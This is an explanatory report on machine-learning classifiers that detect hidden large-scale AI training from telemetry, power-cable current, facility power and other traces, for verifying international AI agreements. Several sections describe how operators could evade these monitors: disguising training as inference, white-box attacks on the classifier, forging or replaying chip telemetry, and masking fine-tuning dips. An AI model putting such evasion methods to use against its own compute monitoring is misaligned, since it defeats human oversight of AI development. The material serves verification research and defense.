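# Machine-learning classifiers for detecting large AI projects from indirect traces

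## What would such a classifier look for, and why would anyone need one?

A classifier is a machine-learning program that learns from examples to sort observations into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Researchers in AI governance have proposed classifiers that would help detect large AI projects that break an international agreement. The inputs would be traces, which are physical, commercial or human signs of a project that someone can observe without reading its code, data or model. Examples include electricity use, chip purchases, new buildings and hiring. The user would be a verifier, meaning the state, agency or inspector that checks whether the parties keep the agreement. The operator runs the hardware and may want to hide what it does.

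In 2026, researchers built and tested classifiers that recognise the training of an AI model on hardware that a sensor already monitors. A classifier that could recognise a whole hidden project from scattered traces, without knowing where to look, is still a proposal.

### What an agreement might forbid

The proposals mostly limit training, which creates or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). They tend to permit inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Training is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. One domestic precedent is a US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, as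 described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further by having member states cap the total FLOP of training runs and restrict some research into AI algorithms. Runs below a "Monitored Threshold" would need no approval. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, such as those that exceed an agreed computing capacity.

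How much a verifier could see depends heavily on how high the compute limit is. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for data centres, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of that many H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only some 500 data centres in the world exceed even 10 megawatts. But if the limit were a hundred times lower, a thousand chips would reach it in the same 23 days on about 1.3 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

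An inspector with full access to the code at a known site could settle most questions about the site by reading it, but states have good reason to refuse that access. Scher and Thiergart think that code and model weights could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Proposed ways to check a training run without exposing it include chips that keep secure logs and a data centre, trusted by both sides, where the verifier re-runs pieces of the declared work. Both need trustworthy hardware, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge the security features of current AI chips unlikely to be robust. A verifier can't negotiate access to a site that nobody has declared, so traces may be all it has.

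Classifiers that rely on indirect traces can support rules about how much training happens and where, but they are of little use for rules about what a model is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that an observer cannot easily tell whether a model in training is meant to help society or to serve criminals, because the hardware is the same and at most the code and data differ. Shavit compares this with uranium, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on their configuration and how long they run.

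### Hidden uses and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The first is to check that reported clusters (groups of linked chips) do no large-scale work beyond what their operators declare. The second is to check that there are no large undeclared clusters, whether in a hidden part of a known data centre or at a separate site. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale work would occupy that many chips for several months.

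Checking declared sites and searching for undeclared ones call for different classifiers. At a declared site, the verifier knows the address and the type of chip, and may be able to attach a sensor. The classifier only has to determine whether the hardware is training a model now, and the verifier can produce examples for it to learn from by running training and inference on similar chips. A search for undeclared sites covers a whole country from a distance, and there is no catalogue of known hidden AI projects from which a classifier could learn.

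Success at one task does not make up for failure at the other. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. They add that a violator could also combine a little undeclared use at declared sites with a modest hidden cluster, keeping each too small to attract notice.

### What training does to the hardware

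A training run repeats one step a very large number of times. In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they use that error to calculate the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. In a large run, many chips share this work, so they must then exchange and combine their gradients, which is called synchronisation. Finally, the optimizer (the rule for changing the weights) applies the update, and the next step begins.

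Each part of a training step loads the hardware differently. The forward and backward passes keep the chips' arithmetic units busy and draw a lot of power. During synchronisation, traffic fills the network between the chips, which have less to compute and draw less power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) treat this alternation, the training cadence, as the signature of training at a data centre's electricity meter. It repeats about once a second. Because every step waits for the slowest chip, the chips' power use rises and falls together, and the rhythm can remain detectable even when one meter adds up the power of thousands of them. The weight update is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and it shows up as a brief, deep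 dip in a chip's power.

Inference has no backward pass or weight update. In a language model, it has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the user's prompt, which is short, intense work. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, at lower power. Kimpson and colleagues model a busy server as adding and removing users' requests at every decoding step, so the workload keeps changing and no steady beat develops. Their data-centre traces are simulated, and they chose the strength of the fluctuations in the inference model themselves.

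Training and inference also differ at the level of the whole cluster. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run that year to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with characteristic patterns of traffic between the chips and little to the internet. An inference service exchanges data with its users all day.

The line between training and inference is less clear in practice. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller data set, uses the same kind of step as the original training, but on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two. The model spends long stretches producing answers for grading, which is inference, and its weights are updated in between.

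The traces further from the chip come from the project's size. A large cluster gives off heat and needs a building with heavy cooling, and somebody has to buy the chips and hire the staff.

| Trace | What it can reveal | Who can observe it | Must the operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry: a chip's readings of its own power, temperature, memory use and so on | Whether the chip is training | The operator, a cloud provider that rents out the chip, or a verifier who receives the readings | Yes, and the readings must be genuine |
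| Current in a chip's power cable | Whether the chip is training, including single weight updates | An inspector with a clamp-on sensor | Yes for access, no for the readings themselves |
| Power at the facility's input | The training cadence of a large run, and the rough size of the site | An inspector with a meter; for size alone, an intelligence service with grid data | Yes for a meter on site, no for grid data |
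| Heat and buildings | The location and rough size of a possible data centre | Any state with satellites or access to commercial images | No |
| Chip shipments and money | Purchases that exceed the needs of declared sites | Customs services, banks, chip sellers, intelligence services | No, though sellers and exporting states may have to |
| Staff and publications | A team with the size and skills for a frontier project | Intelligence services, readers of public sources, insiders who report | No, except for formal interviews |

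In the last column, cooperation means that an operator may have to let the verifier in, report truthfully, or both. Telemetry needs both, unless secure hardware protects the readings, because software under the operator's control collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp chose to measure current for this reason. Current is a side channel, a physical effect of computation that an outsider can measure. The operator cannot rewrite the readings of a sensor that belongs to the verifier, but can still refuse to have the sensor in the building.

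Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods along similar lines. Five need little or no access to the suspected state: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which require consent, and two depend on special features in the chips. Only the methods that work without consent can be used against a hidden site, but they reveal the least about what the computers there are doing. A satellite image, for example, might show a large, hot building but not whether the computers inside are training a model.

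### How a classifier turns a trace into an alarm

A classifier is built from labelled examples. For a power classifier, someone runs training jobs and other jobs on known chips, records the power each time, and labels each recording with the type of job. A raw recording may contain millions of readings, so the designer reduces it to a few numbers called features, such as its average power, how much the power varies, or how strongly it repeats about once a second. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of features that separate the labels. The finished classifier gives each new recording a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles those of training jobs. The verifier sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

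Rahman and Tajdari use a random forest for this, and so do Gargiulo and Kulp. A random forest consists of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples. Each tree classifies a recording through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and the forest's score is essentially the share of trees that classify the recording as "training".

To see how well a classifier works, the designer tries it on recordings that played no part in building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test has 100 recordings of forbidden training and 1,000 of permitted work:

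| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training (100) | 95 hits | 5 misses |
| Permitted work (1,000) | 20 false alarms | 980 correctly cleared |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, here 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it wrongly flags, here 2%. Papers often report accuracy instead, the share of all recordings classified correctly. Accuracy is 97.7% in this example, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 91% on the same test.

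Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, 47.5 in this case. After an alarm, the odds that the recording shows forbidden training are 47.5 times what they were before. Those odds still depend on the base rate, which is how common violations are among everything the verifier checks.

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept extra false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer a higher threshold that wrongly flags fewer customers.

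This problem differs from spam filtering in the resources of the opponent, who may be a state. A classifier learns from past examples, but the operator of an AI project can change what the next example looks like. A classifier that scores well on ordinary training runs may therefore miss training that the operator has deliberately reshaped to look like inference. The held-out disguise test is more demanding. The designer leaves one kind of disguise out of the labelled examples, then checks whether the classifier still catches it. Even this test covers only disguises that the designer thought of.

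Scher and Thiergart suggested a way to depend less on examples of cheating. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running approved inference, and record their power draw as a baseline. Afterwards the inspector would need only the power readings, and would investigate any that strayed too far from the baseline. A one-class model applies this idea by learning only what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. The recordings it learns from have to be complete and genuine, since it will also flag legitimate work that is missing from them.

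### From proposal to experiment

Much of the later work starts from Shavit's design of March 2023, which is meant to provide something closer to proof and does not use a classifier. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and operators would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors could then match the snapshots against the transcripts. Monitoring the supply chain would stop anyone from amassing unrecorded chips.

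A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads. A company would list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, collect labelled recordings on each, and fit a classifier or set simple thresholds. It would then compare the results with what customers declare, and follow up when the two disagree or the classifier's confidence is low. There was some evidence that this could work, since earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model architectures. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and real customers' workloads are more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false positive could lead to a report to a regulator. The experiments of 2026 still rely on workloads that the researchers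 ran or simulated.

Later that same year, in work on agreements between states, Wasil and colleagues suggested that classifiers could search satellite data for AI facilities, an idea they took from efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cankaya came closer to a detector of whole projects in *Are you secretly training AI?*, a four-week course project from August 2024. Cankaya argues that an operator might mask any one signature, such as power, cooling or hardware, but that the combination would still reveal a large site. The argument is plausible, but Cankaya presents it as theory, without data.

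Others were more doubtful. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart warned that many classifiers built on power or network readings looked easy to fool. Slowing training by 20% might make it resemble inference, and a state could accept that slowdown. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues considered both workload classification and satellite images supplements to stronger methods. They thought classification was too coarse to fully complete any of the verification tasks, though an operator trying to evade it may set off another check. Neither report had results from tests of a classifier against an operator who was trying to hide. The treaty proposal published in November 2025 still made distinguishing inference from training the starting point of its chip monitoring.

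Four studies in 2026 tested detection against attempts at disguise. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on chip telemetry in June, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested one on the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip in September. In October, Kimpson and colleagues, including the lead author of the sceptical 2025 report, tried to detect training from a data centre's simulated power use. In November, Kimpson (2026) tested a one-class model, again on one H200, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. All four studies concern hidden uses of hardware that the verifier already monitors. For undeclared sites, the data exist separately in satellite archives, customs files and bank reports, but no one has yet built a classifier that combines them, so none has been tested against someone trying to hide.

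## Can a chip's own readings show that it is training a model?

The idea of detecting hidden work from a computer's own counters predates any proposed AI treaty. One early target was covert cryptocurrency mining, in which criminals use other people's machines to earn digital coins. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, recorded 28 processor counters ten times a second on two laptops. The laptops ran either one of 11 kinds of mining or one of 11 demanding but legitimate tasks, such as a game or a video call. A random forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with at least 99.9% accuracy, using only five seconds of readings. But a profile learned on one processor was useless on a different one. Gangwal and colleagues also noted that miners could obscure the pattern in the readings, but assumed that they would not, because doing so slows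 the mining and cuts the profit. That assumption is reasonable for criminals seeking profit, but much less safe for a state that wants a forbidden model.

Three years later, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tried something similar on a supercomputer's graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models. They wanted to help operators run the machine efficiently. Given one minute of seven readings per chip, their best classifier, again a random forest, picked the right one of 26 neural-network designs 93% of the time. Every labelled job in the data set was AI training, so the experiment did not test whether a classifier can tell AI jobs from other computing, or training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore read too much into this work when they cite it as evidence that AI jobs are distinguishable from other computing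 when nobody disguises them.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use where operators cooperate, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test that June.

### Nine signals, once a second

Nvidia's chips measure their own activity, and a program on the host (the computer containing the chip) can get the readings through Nvidia's management library, NVML. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them: how busy the chip's processing units are, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host. Collecting these once a second adds almost nothing to the running time, whereas a more detailed profiler, which other researchers used to distinguish kinds of inference, adds 12 to 53 times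 the original running time. The nine readings also don't directly reveal code, data or weights, so a company could share them more readily than it could give an inspector access to its systems.

The recordings come from 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours in total, on nine types of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The chip trained a model in 867 runs and ran inference in 352. The other 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs.

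The classifier works on short windows of time. A 30-second window holds 30 readings of each signal, or 270 numbers, which the researchers condense into 166 features. Most are simple statistics, 13 for each signal, such as its average, spread and extremes. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself one, two, five, ten or twenty seconds earlier. The rest describe both relations between signals and longer patterns, such as how memory use grows, how regularly the power rises and falls, and how much of the time the chip is idle.

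A random forest of 400 trees then classifies each window. The version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend works in two steps. The first forest separates AI from other computing using every feature, including the absolute levels of power and memory, which help with this distinction. If the first forest classifies the work as AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The researchers removed the absolute levels from this second step because they depend on the type of chip and the size of the model, and an operator can adjust them fairly easily. The second forest therefore relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings.

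A simple threshold would not have been enough to identify training. Training tends to fall within a characteristic range of arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. But when Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of other AI work on one type of H100, 101 fell within the same range. Prefill, the prompt-reading phase of inference, matched training almost exactly. Combinations of features also matter. A linear model given the same 166 features reached 89.8% accuracy, about eight points below the forest.

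Tracking a repeating pattern requires at least two readings per cycle, so recordings taken once a second cannot properly resolve training steps that repeat about once a second. The classifier must get most of its information from slower patterns, such as sustained load, memory that fills up and stays full, or repeated passes through the data. That makes the results more impressive, but it also means that the classifier does not directly detect the individual weight updates that define training.

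### How accurate it is

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier by cross-validation: they trained it on four fifths of the runs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every run had been tested once. Accuracy was 98.2%, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. These rates are for 30-second windows, not whole runs. There are 2,880 such windows in a day for each chip, so a verifier would need to combine many of them before acting on an alarm. Shortening the windows to five seconds lowered accuracy only slightly, to 98.15%.

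The test behind these figures must have included most of the disguised runs, with similar ones among the training examples, because it covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. The paper nevertheless introduces the figures as a baseline without disguise. Rahman and Tajdari give two other figures for undisguised runs alone. The classifier made no errors on new runs when its training examples came from all nine types of chip. When they left a whole workload out of the training examples, accuracy averaged 97.6%. The second figure is more relevant to a verifier, because a real data centre will run programs that nobody recorded in advance.

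The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware, where the cryptomining detector had failed. The researchers left out one type of chip at a time, built the classifier on recordings from the other eight, and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine. For the ninth, the B200, the paper gives 99.8% in its table of results and 99.4% in its text. The classifier seems to work on new chips because it was built on varied examples. A classifier built on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, while one built on a single data-centre chip stayed above 90% on the others. The test somewhat overstates the classifier's ability, because many of the programs were probably familiar to it even when the chip was new. The researchers ran much of the same work on several types of chip.

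Rahman and Tajdari mention that the collection lacks large data-processing jobs. They say it also lacks inference services with many simultaneous users, which a large commercial data centre spends much of its time running. The collection has no reinforcement learning either. Its other categories of training (supervised training, two ways of spreading training over several chips, light fine-tuning and the disguised runs) account for all 867 training runs. Reinforcement learning mixes inference with weight updates, so it could look much like some of the disguised runs even when the operator has nothing to hide. A verifier would want to know how the classifier handles it before relying on the headline figures.

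### Five rounds of disguise

In each round of the main experiment, the researchers first played the evader and devised disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses. They then played the monitor and rebuilt the classifier with recordings of those disguises added to its examples, a step they call hardening. In some rounds they also added new features or more examples of ordinary inference. By the end there were 20 families of disguise.

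In the fifth round, the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked (white-box). The table gives detection rates and their range across the disguises in each round.

| Round | Class of disguise | Classifier with no experience of disguises | Classifier from the round before | Hardened classifier, with the tested disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
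| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations and variations of earlier classes | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Disguises for training spread over up to eight chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

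The low numbers in the third column support Scher and Thiergart's warning that a classifier trained only on examples of undisguised training is easy to fool. In the second round, it failed completely to detect one of the disguises.

Once hardening had added a disguise to the classifier's examples, the classifier caught it 100% of the time in every round. This seems inconsistent with the 98.9% detection rate over nearly the whole collection, unless the two figures count errors differently. In the held-out disguise test (last column), mean accuracy was 95.2% over the 18 families that needed no inside knowledge and 92.2% over all 20, including the two white-box families. Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted the mean for all 20 families as 98.2%, but that is the classifier's overall accuracy.

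An average is a poor guide here because a real operator would not pick a disguise at random. The classifier did worst, at 43%, against a white-box disguise of a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's weights. It caught 87% of white-box disguises of full fine-tuning. One disguise from the first round, which required no inside knowledge and only changed how busy the chip looked, held the hardened classifier to 59%.

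The fourth column may be a better guide to what would happen in practice. In the held-out test, the classifier still learns from other disguises of the same round, which are often similar. An operator who invents a new disguise faces a classifier trained only on earlier rounds. That classifier caught about half of the training in round 3 and as little as 6% in round 5. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest structurally favours the defender, since each disguise stops working once the classifier has learned it. But in their experiment the defender received labelled recordings of every disguise. A real verifier that misses a disguised run gets no such recording and may not discover the run for years.

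A verifier could detect disguised training more reliably by watching for longer. If a disguised run sets off the alarm in 43% of its windows and permitted work does so in 3%, the two will be distinguishable within an hour, but only if the misses are spread more or less at random. The 43% is an average over three variants of the disguise, and if one variant goes undetected in nearly every window, watching it for longer will help little. False alarms may also cluster on particular kinds of permitted work.

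The best results, at least 99.6%, came from training that used several chips at once. These results matter most for a limit on large projects, which would use thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them to the distinctive traffic between chips that share a training job. This explanation is plausible, but the nine signals cover only traffic between a chip and its host, and chips in one server mostly exchange data over a separate, faster link. The classifier must have detected much of this traffic indirectly, through its effects on the other readings. The researchers used at most eight chips, all in one server. They expect training across many servers to remain recognisable because it needs so much communication, but they have not tested this.

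On balance, the classifier is strongest where an agreement would need it most, and the hardest cases are small jobs on one chip. That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, all the disguises used PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI, and a capable operator could write lower-level code that controls the chip more finely. Second, Rahman and Tajdari treat the white-box evader as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Between rival states this might be the normal case, because each side would want to examine the classifier before accepting its alarms as evidence, and could then study it for weaknesses.

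### When the operator controls the readings

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company collects the readings through its own system and the customer controls only the programs it runs. A scheme like the one in *Governing Through the Cloud* could therefore use such a classifier now, at least as one source of evidence.

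The assumption fails when a verifier monitors an operator who owns the hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Ansari attributes this to Nvidia having designed the counters for debugging, without considering that an owner might want to deceive someone. An operator could make up readings, or record a chip during permitted inference and replay the recording while it trains. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that no amount of hardening can solve this, and they are surely right, because the replayed readings come from real inference.

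Rahman and Tajdari did check unfalsified readings, by comparing the chip power reported by one desktop computer with a smart plug's measurements at the wall over 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the chip reported came with 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the telemetry was accurate. Some of the disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, which the chip's readings left out but the plug picked up. The gap between wall power and reported chip power then grew to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. An independent meter would thus make both disguise and forgery harder, though the comparison would be less clear on a server with eight chips and other loads than on a desktop.

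For telemetry itself, Rahman and Tajdari set out three protections that the hardware would have to provide:

- **Protected read-out.** The monitoring program must get the readings from a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot alter, such as a sealed area of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip).
- **Signed transmission.** The chip signs each message with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that nobody can substitute other readings on the way. The signature also covers a fresh random number, or nonce, so an old recording fails the check even though its original signature was valid.
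- **Verified software.** Before the monitor starts, the hardware checks that its code is the approved version. The check includes the classifier's own trees and the code that calculates the features. Otherwise an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

All three are necessary. For example, a valid signature on a forged reading is useless, and even a genuine reading is useless if someone has tampered with the classifier.

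Some of the necessary parts exist in commercial products. In May 2026, Nvidia launched a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). According to Nvidia's announcement, a program on the owner's machine streams power, temperature and other readings to a cloud service. The service can also perform attestation, daily or on demand, in which a chip signs evidence about its firmware and configuration and Nvidia compares this with the expected values. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It helps to show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. But the readings still reach Nvidia through software on the owner's machine, where the owner could falsify them. This does not matter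 for the service's intended use, because an owner who wants to find overheating chips has no reason to falsify the readings.

It is also unclear whether protected hardware would withstand attacks by a state that has the chips in its own building. Monfared and colleagues list a series of successful attacks on the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors. Researchers have also cheaply broken Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which is meant to shield work on the chip from its host. Nvidia does not claim to withstand advanced physical attacks. Ansari accepts that no chip will be tamper-proof and argues for the lower standard of tamper evidence, which requires that interference leave marks an inspector can find. International nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. That seems the right standard for an agreement, but it requires visits by inspectors, which telemetry might otherwise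 have made less frequent.

The protections would also be slow to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that a more ambitious feature, a tamper-resistant counter of all the operations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Adapting the counters already in chips would be the cheapest route, but in Ansari's comparison of three designs it is also the weakest against an adversary.

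### Measuring a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues try to do without the protections. They assume that the operator may have tampered with both the host and the chip, so their verifier uses no readings from the chip. Instead, it sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

Researchers built four kinds of puzzle, each of which loads a different part of the chip. One is a search through many guesses, which the chip can make in parallel. Another is a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before. A third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same specialised circuits as AI models. In tests on an H100 and an older chip, the T4, the chips solved the puzzles more slowly when a language model was running at the same time, and larger models generally slowed them more. Running such puzzles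 continuously takes circuits away from legitimate work and raises the power bill.

The fourth puzzle, the most practical of the set, tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it sends fresh random numbers, which the chip must combine with the stored data before returning the result. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a large model, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. In one test, the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion weights, which could not fit beside the stored data, and the delay revealed it. The challenges are brief and infrequent, so they barely slow the chip, but the stored data takes up most of its memory by design.

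None of this shows that a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as a study of how to detect training, but the language models in these tests were running inference. The puzzles show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not why. They would therefore be better suited to enforcing a rule that certain chips must stay idle than a rule that allows inference but forbids training. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds for what counts as late, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate to compare with the telemetry classifier's.

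Use between states raises a further difficulty. To stop an operator from passing the puzzles to another machine, Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic. The fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not the individual one. They accept that another chip of the same type could answer instead, and an operator with thousands of identical chips would always have a spare. The verifier could stop declared chips from standing in for one another by challenging them all at once, but an undeclared chip could still answer for one of them.

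## Can a sensor on the power cable replace the operator's own readings?

The telemetry classifier and the timing puzzles both depend on equipment that the operator controls. A verifier could instead use its own instrument to measure the current flowing into a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp do this with a Rogowski coil, which wraps around the chip's power cable without touching the metal inside. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field around the cable, which induces a small voltage in the coil. The voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so adding it up over time recovers the fluctuations in the current.

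A coil of this kind does not register steady current, and the one in this experiment responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 per second. It therefore can't measure the chip's average power draw or directly detect a pattern that repeats once a second. But the current into a busy chip ripples constantly, and the strength of the ripple varies with the work. The researchers calculate that strength every two milliseconds, and slow patterns appear in the resulting curve, called the envelope.

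The amount of power a machine draws reveals little about the amount of work it does, so losing the average matters less than one might expect. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a verifier with a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The energy a chip needs per operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator chooses. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100 chips, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's entire capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler format can run faster.) The limit fell to about 6% only under tight restrictions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work. A verifier who has only the power cable therefore needs to study the pattern of the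 current.

### What the verifier gains, and what it has to ask for

Unlike telemetry, the coil's readings never pass through the operator's software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power readings as hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and suggests using them to check other readings. If a chip's telemetry looked like inference while its current looked like training, the mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

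Rahman, who co-wrote the telemetry study, is also turning to external sensors. The follow-up project's Manifund funding page, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, gives false telemetry as the reason. The project would monitor six consumer chips with a Rogowski coil, a thermal camera, microphones and other sensors. The coil is one of the cheaper items, at $150.

The hardest part is getting access, because somebody has to open the server, fit the coil and leave recording equipment next to it. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to put a device between each chip and its power supply. A large site would need thousands of these devices.

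Each side would also need safeguards against the other. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. To reassure the operator, inspectors would read the devices only on site and under supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do, and the operator could take a random sample apart to look for unauthorised functions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes off-chip power measurements among its monitoring methods, but its notes describe them as a source of clues. For reasonable assurance, the drafters expect to need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspectors.

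### Recognising training in five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current into one H200 about ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 were of inference, using 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights each. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, mostly single operations such as sorting numbers, copying memory or multiplying matrices.

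The researchers reduce each recording to 30 features that don't depend on the absolute size of the current. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations are spread across high and low frequencies, and the other eight describe the envelope, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. A two-stage random forest, similar to the one for telemetry, then classifies the recording.

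On models that had played no part in building it, the classifier reached an accuracy of 97% and a macro-F1 of 0.955. Macro-F1 guards against a score that looks good only because one class is common. For each class, F1 combines recall (the detection rate for that class) with precision, which is the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

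If either share is low, it pulls F1 down. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally. A program that labeled every recording "training" would have 55% accuracy on these recordings but a macro-F1 of only 0.24.

Training can be recognized by a dip in current at each weight update. The current's envelope stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes. To apply an update, the chip fetches the weights and gradients from memory, does a little arithmetic on each and writes the results back. Its arithmetic units are idle for most of this time, so the chip draws less current. The coil can detect a single dip, which telemetry taken once a second could not.

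The recording equipment does not have to be especially fast. Almost all the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and training and inference differ most clearly below 200. Accuracy was still 96% with about 300,000 readings a second instead of ten million, and about 95% with 38,000.

The models in the recordings only processed prompts, so the figures leave out answer generation, which is a large part of a commercial service's workload. This omission probably did not make the test easier, because prompt processing is the phase of inference that most resembles training.

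### Four disguises

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four different ways and made 170 recordings of each. For each disguise, they hardened the classifier with examples of the other three and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the fourth, which hides a light form of fine-tuning. A similar disguise had also been the hardest to detect from telemetry.

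The fourth disguise worked well because the classifier averages its features over the full five seconds of a recording, and the weight update took up only about 1% of that time. The update still affected the current, but the averaging hid the effect. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that compares the deepest 20-millisecond dip in the envelope with the envelope's typical level. If the dip is deep enough, and what remains of the signal consists mostly of slow fluctuations, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is merely idle. The envelope fell by about 68% in a typical recording of this disguise, and the rule raised detection to at least 98%.

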